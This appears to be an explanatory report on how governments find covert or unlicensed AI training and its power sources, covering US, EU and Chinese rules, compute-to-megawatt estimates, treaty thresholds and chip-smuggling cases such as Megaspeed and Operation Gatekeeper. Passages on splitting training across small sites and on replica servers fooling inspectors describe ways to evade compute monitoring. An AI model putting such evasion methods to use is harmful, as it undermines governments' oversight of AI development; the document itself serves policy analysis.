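# How governments detect covert or unlicensed AI development and the reactors that could power it

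## What counts as unlicensed, and which agencies look for it

Detecting covert or unlicensed AI development means finding AI projects that their operators hide from a government or run without a legally required permission. It also includes finding nuclear reactors that could power such projects off the public grid. US officials already trace smuggled AI chips, and the European Commission receives notices about the largest models. Much of the rest is still proposals by researchers, who borrow from nuclear safeguards, customs enforcement and the policing of electricity theft and radio spectrum.

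Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence to train an AI model, and China's registration rules apply to services offered to the public rather than to training. An activity is therefore "unlicensed" only under a particular law, such as an export rule or a reactor statute. "Covert" describes AI development that the operator hides from an authority that is entitled to know about it or determined to find out. A data centre can advertise openly for customers while running on chips that lacked an export licence, and an American company can train a very large model in secret without breaking any federal law on AI.

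### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats the process many times. This work suits specialised chips that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparison, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, connects them with a fast network, and supplies power and cooling. A training run typically takes weeks or months and produces a file that anyone who has it can copy, so an authority that wants to prevent a model from existing has to find the project before the run ends.

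The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure captures both. The Commission estimates that training a typical model with one billion parameters takes about 10^23 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25. A single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need roughly 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, so developers use thousands at once.

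The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Analysts also cannot observe FLOP from outside a facility, so they have to infer it from evidence such as satellite images of the building and records of its electricity use.

### Permissions and notices

The current US text is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), those provisions cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without a statute. *The Trump Administration Has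 Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, holds that the framework is voluntary in name only. That may be right for companies that deal with Washington on every release, but it matters less for a hidden project, because the framework relies on developers coming forward.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It had been the only federal rule under which a large private data centre could count as "undeclared" because of its computing power alone.

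*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar now before Congress, would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator is running. Developers of "advanced" AI would then need a federal permit, would have to open their data centres to the regulator, and could face up to 20 years in prison for the worst violations, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins leaves open whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill.

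Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. Because developers allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total FLOP before the main training run begins, so a notice can be due before any training has taken place. The notice must state the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

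The duty has large gaps as a way to find covert projects. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the Union market. A company that trains a model and never offers it in Europe may well owe no notice. Whether a company must give notice of a half-finished run can therefore depend on what it intends to do with the result, which sensors cannot detect. *Article 2*, in Mishcon's copy of the Act, also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

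China comes closest to requiring a licence, but its rules apply to the release of AI services rather than their development. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. They exempt development that does not serve the public in China. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank that criticises the system, says this registration has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use.

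US export controls regulate the hardware, and breaches are common enough to keep investigators busy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced chips. Whether a recipient needs a licence depends on its ownership as well as its location. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance under which a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is. D:5 is the export rules' list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A November 2026 rule extends the controls to large-scale rental of computing power to such firms.

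A restricted chip in China does not by itself prove an offence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. If licensed deliveries begin, an investigator who finds an H200 in Shanghai will need its paperwork to tell whether it was smuggled.

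The remaining permissions have nothing to do with AI as such, though a project may need several of them.

| Permission or duty | What triggers it | Authority | Does it cover training itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licence | Sending advanced chips to restricted countries or to firms headquartered there; large-scale rental to such firms | BIS | Only through the hardware |
| EU AI Act notice | A general-purpose model for the EU market above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, as a notice; no approval needed |
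| Chinese assessment and filing | Offering certain generative AI services to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | No |
| US spectrum licence | Operating many kinds of radio transmitter, including satellite links | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | No |
| US reactor licence | Building or running a civil power reactor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | No |
| US air permit | Installing gas turbines or large generators on site | Mostly state and local air agencies | No |
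| Building permit | Constructing or converting a site | Local government | No |
| US reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025 (repealed) | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Commerce Department | Yes, as a report |

The incidental permits vary in their value as evidence. A data centre connected by fibre-optic cable can do all its computing without a spectrum licence. A site with its own gas turbines usually has to apply for an air permit, and the application records the size of its power plant. The NRC learns about a reactor project from its licence application before construction starts, although several states and start-ups have gone to court over whether the smallest designs need an NRC licence.

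### Smuggling rings, undeclared facilities and state projects

Smuggling rings move controlled chips to a buyer or country other than the declared one, which export officials call diversion. The offence is complete once the chips move, regardless of how they are later used, and it leaves traces in invoices, customs entries and company registers. The most prominent current case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite *The New York Times*. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. The allegations remain unproven, but the suspicion arose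 from a commercial relationship and did not depend on finding a hidden building.

An undeclared private facility poses nearly the opposite problem. It may have bought every chip lawfully, and its legal breach may be slight, such as a missing notice in Brussels or a missing air permit in Texas, or there may be no breach at all. But it leaves strong physical traces because it occupies a large building, draws a great deal of power and employs people who talk. Lawful data centres leave the same traces, so false alarms are the main hazard.

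Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what runs inside it, so Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. They suggest that a site's electricity use can give a rough estimate of its computation, but perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. They expect that even on-site inspectors would need chips that log their own activity to recognise an unauthorised training run.

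A secret state project is typically covert but not unlicensed, because the government running it is the one that would issue the permits, and no international agreement yet limits the size of a training run. Other states still want to know about such projects. They have to rely largely on informants and on national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intercepts.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out what inspectors would have to confirm under a future treaty: that declared computing matched its description, that known data centres did no unreported work, and that nobody kept hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. National intelligence is one of the six layers of verification they propose. States have long experience of it and can act alone, but other parties cannot easily check the findings,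 and its effectiveness is unclear. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers.

The categories can overlap. A state project may get its chips from a smuggling ring, for example, and the ring is probably easier to find than the rest of the project.

### Who holds which evidence

No single agency is responsible for finding covert AI development, and the useful records are spread across agencies that collect them for older tasks. BIS keeps the export licences, investigates breaches and sends officers on end-use checks to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Customs services hold the shipping declarations. The FBI investigates smuggling as a crime, as well as foreign espionage inside the United States. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, and Wasil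 and colleagues propose that banks similarly flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware.

The EU AI Office handles the notices on large models, and the Commission must publish a list of models it classes as carrying systemic risk. Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model that nobody reported if it "becomes aware" of one. The Commission can also designate a model after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. But the article doesn't provide a method for finding models that developers haven't reported.

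Utilities and grid operators hold electricity data, and the energy regulators that oversee them are concerned with prices and reliability. Malaysia may soon combine this data with trade records. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

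The FCC licenses and polices radio transmitters inside the United States, while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates frequencies and satellite filings between countries. Oversight of reactors is formally divided in a similar way, with the NRC licensing civil plants in the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checking states' declarations about their nuclear material. Unlike the ITU, the IAEA has inspectors, and it routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan visits, but no equivalent agency exists for data centres.

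Intelligence agencies handle secret collection abroad, and their public documents contain little about AI. The clearest instruction in the United States is in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which recommends that the agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects with national security implications. The plan also calls for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials on chip diversion. It doesn't describe a method or name a programme for finding hidden training runs.

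Since then, officials have mostly talked about the reverse problem, foreign spies in American companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. In an October 2026 interview reported in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026), he said China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have significant technical capability and spoke of hardening American systems against attack. His reported remarks do not address how the United States would detect a secret project in any of those countries. This omission is weak evidence either way, because an agency with a working method would have good reason to hide it.

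Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a world-class model in January 2025 caught US intelligence "off guard", according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. DeepSeek had by then been openly publishing its models and technical papers for more than a year. Warner's remark is one senator's judgement, and the agencies may have improved since.

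## How large a covert AI project has to be

DeepSeek-R1, the model that caught US intelligence off guard, was a small project by the standards of American laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Roughly 1,200 H100s could do that much computation in 100 days, in a building drawing about 1.5 MW. The largest American training runs take over a hundred times as many operations. How hard a covert project is to find depends heavily on its size, which simple arithmetic can estimate fairly well.

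### From operations to megawatts

The number of chips follows from the size of the run, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice, since chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A second formula turns chips into electricity:

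facility power = chips × power per chip

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kW, or about 1.3 kW including its share of the server, network and cooling.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's repealed executive order, needs about 29,000 H100 chips and 38 MW to finish in 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over the 100 days. The chips and power needed are proportional to the size of the run, so 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips and 4 MW, and 10^24 needs about 290 chips and 0.4 MW.

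The training of Grok 4 provides a rough check on the formula. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI trained the model with about 5 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The formula implies that this took a little under five months, which is plausible.

The estimates depend on assumptions, most of which an outside analyst has to guess. Doubling the length of the training run halves the number of chips needed, while assuming 30 per cent utilisation instead of 40 raises that number by a third. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kW per H100, which would cut the power estimates by nearly a quarter.

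Newer chips need much less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, will use about 1.2 GW to perform up to 2 × 10^21 operations per second. That is 0.6 kW for each H100's worth of computing, so the 10^26 run would need about 17 MW.

Counting racks suggests that 17 MW is slightly low. Nvidia's standard GB200 rack holds 72 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and uses over 100 kW. The run would need about 11,600 of these chips in 160 racks, which would use more than 16 MW before cooling. The racks would cover only about 80 square metres of floor. Such a site is conspicuous mostly because of the equipment that brings in power and removes heat.

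### The limits in proposed agreements

Several groups have drafted international agreements that would limit training. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose banning runs above 10^24 and monitoring those above 10^22.

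| Total FLOP | H100s for a 100-day run | Facility power | Rule at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kW | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | Ban (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licence (Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues); EU notice, in force |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 38 MW | US reporting duty, repealed |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 380 MW | Ban (Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues) |

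The agencies enforcing these proposals would therefore face very different tasks. A 380 MW site draws as much power as a small city. A 4 MW site is below the roughly 10 MW needed to find data centres reliably in satellite images, and 0.4 MW is an ordinary load for a commercial building.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they prefer to err on the strict side. They also note that capable models already exist just above their ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

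Some of the drafts also limit the size of the cluster, whatever it is running, so an inspector can check compliance by counting chips. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second, about 100 H100s, and Aguirre above 10^18, about 1,000. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, draw some 20 kW and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. One such cluster is harmless under their own limits, so the rule makes sense mainly as a defence against many small clusters working together.

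A project may also start from a published or stolen model and train it further. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for this further training, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days. Sensors outside the building are unlikely to detect a site that small.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that, as limits fall, the search for hidden sites stops working first, while tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known data centres remain workable. That seems right for new chips, because a handful of companies make them, but it is less reassuring about chips that buyers already own.

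### Why the footprint is shrinking

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold. Matching a model that takes 29,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 after three years at the slower rate and about 130 at the faster one. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own.

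The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that were the most capable of their time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define the models they regulate. Anthropic has urged a limit of 10^25 since June.

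In *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the disclosure, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, and noted that the totals include the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26. He guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing, close to what the formula gives for 10^26. He thought the consequences for verification depend on how much training the dangerous capabilities need, which the disclosure doesn't establish.

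Anthropic's figures are for a leading laboratory using its own unpublished methods. A hidden project without those methods would need a larger run to get the same result. It might also gain less from the methods it did have, because many algorithmic improvements help large runs more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, of up to 10^19 FLOP, with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency slightly less than doubled each year, well short of threefold or sixfold. The experiment covered only the first stage of training and scored the models on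 fairly easy tests, so it may understate the progress. Still, it is another reason not to apply the frontier's rate to a small covert project.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, once projected that better hardware and algorithms together would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years. But a covert project may not be able to get the newest chips. With Nvidia's older A100, which peaks at about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, the 10^26-operation run would need some 96,000 chips. Where export controls work, they should make a hidden project larger and easier to find.

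Spreading a training run over several sites makes each part smaller without changing the run's total size. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, which requires very fast links and favours a single campus. Newer methods exchange results less often, so distant sites can share one run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, which is small by frontier standards. The paper warns that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if the approach keeps scaling.

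Lawful developers have had less reason to spread training across sites. Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for two years, because the largest data centres were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think anyone breaking a training ban would probably spread the work, so monitors might have to cover sites with as few as 5,000 chips. A 10^26 run on H100s would occupy about six such sites, each drawing 6.5 MW.

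Splitting the project across several sites would make each one harder to notice, but the project would still have to buy at least 29,000 chips, and it would have more buildings, suppliers and staff to hide. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

### Experiments and running the finished model

The formulas describe one training run that succeeds at the first attempt, but a real project also needs chips to find out what works. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because it is needed for experiments, for producing artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. If many improvements can be seen only in large runs, a team that has to develop its own methods can't do all its testing on a few dozen chips. A team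 that copies published methods can skip much of this work, but it will stay behind the developers it copies.

Running a model can take as many chips as training it. A model performs about two operations per parameter it uses to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. That comes to about 9 × 10^11 operations per token for a model that uses 450 billion parameters at a time, which is Nesov's guess for Opus 4. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, working at once.

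If each agent writes 100 tokens per second and the chips run at 10 per cent of their peak speed, the agents would occupy about 27,000 H100s, almost as many as the 10^26 run. The assumed speed is low because chips spend more time waiting for data from memory when generating text than when training. The true number of chips could easily be several times lower or higher, since agents also read documents and wait for other programs. The agents would occupy the chips for as long as the research continued, not just for the length of a training run.

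A smaller project could run fewer agents and would get less out of its model. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power. A group that steals a finished model avoids the training run but still needs many chips to use the model at full strength.

Those chips don't have to be in one place, because separate copies of a model can work on separate tasks with little contact between them. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small sites running models may together rival one large data centre while each stays too small to detect.

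## Tracing chips through sales, customs and company records

A covert project has to obtain chips, even if it spreads them across many buildings. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 run would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices, and a purchase of that size leaves records with the chip designer, the server builder, at least one customs service and a bank. Investigators look for discrepancies between those records. They have used this method more than any other, although the public cases concern smuggled hardware and reveal little about what anyone trained on it.

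### From the chip factory to the server builder

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, then joins the processor and several stacks of memory into one unit.

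An auditor could use these companies' order books to estimate how many chips exist. An H100 uses five working memory stacks, so memory deliveries limit how many chips can be made. If a plant packaged more chips than the designer sold, the auditor would ask where the rest went. Tracking chips from the factory would require such accounts, but no government has said it keeps them. The accounts would also miss the AI chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers.

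A chipmaker may be mistaken about who it is supplying. US rules stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor. The problem came to light only because TechInsights took the processor apart. TSMC had made a matching design for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

Nvidia sells mainly to server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Gigabyte, which install the chips in servers and racks. Each server has a serial number, and the builder keeps a record linking it to a buyer. According to NDTV's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, large buyers among these builders have to prove two things about each end customer: that its company records go back three years, and that Chinese nationals don't hold most of its shares. Nvidia says it refuses to approve a sale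 if the builder names a blocked company as the customer. This check depends on the builder naming the real customer, and the builder gets that name from the buyer.

BIS guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs for sellers, including a buyer that never bought advanced chips before the 2022 controls, a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling to run what it ordered, a recent change of owner, and an order far too large for the company's known business. An honest new cloud company may show several of these signs, so they are reasons to ask questions rather than evidence of an offence. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that getting chipmakers to vet their customers properly remained a challenge.

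### Shipping papers and payments

A buyer of restricted servers usually signs a statement that names the final user and promises not to pass the machines on. Singapore's main case is based on such statements. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute someone who lies to a supplier. An anonymous tip led police to search 22 locations in February 2025, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Prosecutors then charged two executives of Aperia Cloud Services with falsely assuring Dell and Supermicro that servers would not go to unauthorised parties. They charged a third man with falsely naming a company he controlled as the end user. Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025) reports the prosecution's estimates of the sums involved, $250 million and $140 million.

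By November 2026 the case had grown to involve five people and six companies, and the newest charges covered 917 servers that two firms bought from an Aperia company in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

A customs entry typically gives the description and value of the goods, the sender, the recipient and the destination. Officers can compare one country's export entry with the next country's import entry, and both with the actual contents of the shipment. They can also check who paid for the goods.

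In Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation, sales, customs and company records all pointed to the same network. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Their shipping papers misdescribed the goods and the recipients, and they received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men. Workers for one of them allegedly relabelled chips with a fake brand so that they could be exported as generic computer parts. The announcement does not specify which mismatch investigators noticed first.

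The payments were even easier to trace in the case of ALX Solutions, a small Californian company. Strohm and Shepard, in *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*, report from the criminal complaint that the company's records showed at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which ever paid it. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a single Chinese firm in January 2024. An honest exporter may sometimes take payment from a third party, but it is suspicious if none of its declared recipients ever pays.

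Researchers outside government can do some of this work with commercial trade data. *Covert Compute*, a September 2026 study by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The method finds only shipments whose papers name the chips, so it misses those sent under a false description, as in Operation Gatekeeper. Physical searches can catch some of these. Malaysian customs officers found $12 million of AI chips in 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

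Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that US agents had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers that they thought likely to end up in China. A tracker shows where a crate goes after its paperwork stops being accurate, and it can provide evidence of an illegal export. But agents have to choose the shipment beforehand and sometimes need a warrant, so trackers are better for confirming a lead than for finding one. Smugglers also know about the technique, which makes a tracker less likely to reach the final buyer.

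### Inspecting the server hall

Once the servers reach their declared destination, BIS can ask to inspect them in an end-use check, which needs the host government's cooperation. Axelrod (2023), then the head of export enforcement at BIS, described to Congress a policy that gives the host 60 days to arrange the visit. If the host misses that deadline, BIS may add the unchecked company to its Unverified List, and continued delay can lead to the stricter Entity List. The Unverified List is for companies whose legitimacy a check could not confirm, according to Kurland (2024), another BIS official. Exporters have to keep fuller records of sales to these companies and cannot use the usual license exceptions.

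Inspectors can compare the serial numbers on invoices with those on machines and check whether the servers are running. Missing numbers, empty racks and sealed boxes are suspicious, though each can have an innocent cause. For example, a new data centre may wait months for its power connection, and a cloud company may move servers between halls.

A case against three men linked to Supermicro suggests that visual inspection of servers isn't enough to detect diversion. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the indictment of a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The department doesn't name the manufacturer, but Epoch AI and others identify it as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the men arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion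 of servers in 2024 and 2025 as the supposed end user, and that many of the servers went on to China. When the manufacturer's auditors visited in August 2025, they allegedly found thousands of non-working replicas in place of the servers. Some of the replicas were allegedly set out again later for a Commerce Department inspection.

The indictment's allegations are not yet proved, and they describe the manufacturer's compliance staff as targets of the deception. The Justice Department says that the purchases totaled $2.5 billion and that at least $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI describes the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. A host government has 60 days to arrange an end-use check, so an inspector would have arrived long after the servers diverted in those roughly three weeks had gone. To detect replicas, inspectors would have to switch on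 a sample of machines and read the chips' serial numbers electronically.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Investigators have applied most of these methods to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States put on its Entity List in November 2026. Its purchases were very large for such a young company. According to the *Financial Times*, a businesswoman named Alice Huang acquired the Singapore unit of a Chinese gaming group in 2023 and renamed it Megaspeed. Senator Cotton's office, citing a press report, put its purchases at nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in a year. The same report described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes.

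The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) is the best account of the investigation. Commerce opened a case in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity, which the statement doesn't describe. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges.

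Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed separately since February 2025. Its home affairs ministry says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June, the day of the check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. By then, American investigators had been looking into a Singaporean company for at least about six months. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had made false declarations about the servers, but gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed.

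The case centres on $4.6 billion of imported hardware, but published accounts differ on what that figure covers. The *Financial Times*, using commercial trade data, reported that the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix imported that amount from one US server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. C4ADS, citing press reports, gives the same sum as Megaspeed's total imports from 2022 to 2025. If the newspaper's dates are right, the period extends six months beyond Nvidia's decision to stop selling, but the total doesn't show how much arrived in those months.

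On either account, this is a very large amount of computing power. At about $30,000 a chip, $4.6 billion would buy around 150,000 H100s, which would need nearly 200 MW and be enough for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The real number of chips is probably lower, since the money also paid for networking and other parts, and many of the chips may be newer, more expensive models. Investigators can still compare the estimate with the power that Megaspeed rented. One of its landlords, Bridge Data Centres, told lenders in February 2026 that it had given another customer 68.4 MW once intended for Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. That is enough power for about 50,000 H100s. Megaspeed's purchase records should show whether it never bought chips for that space or runs them elsewhere.

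According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg has reported that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than its Malaysian data centres hold. Indonesian police who raided another subsidiary found rows of empty racks, according to *The Straits Times*. Neither finding proves that the missing chips went to China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country.

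Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The ministry has since disputed part of this, saying that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared", according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). The ministry is working with customs officers to find out whether any chips left. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count its chips. A complete list of serial numbers, checked against Nvidia's sales records, could settle much of the dispute, but Megaspeed has not disclosed how many chips it owns.

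The Entity List decision doesn't prove diversion either. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies would become involved in diversion, but it named no products or recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Prosecutors would have to prove that particular chips went to particular places.

### Records inside China

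Some of the most specific evidence comes from the chips' destination. Chinese companies borrow against expensive servers, and the lender's filings may list each machine by serial number. In November 2026 Bloomberg found such a filing for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with links to Huang. A local company had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Blackwell chips surface at Shanghai data centre linked to blacklisted Megaspeed*. The rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer that received it in late 2025.

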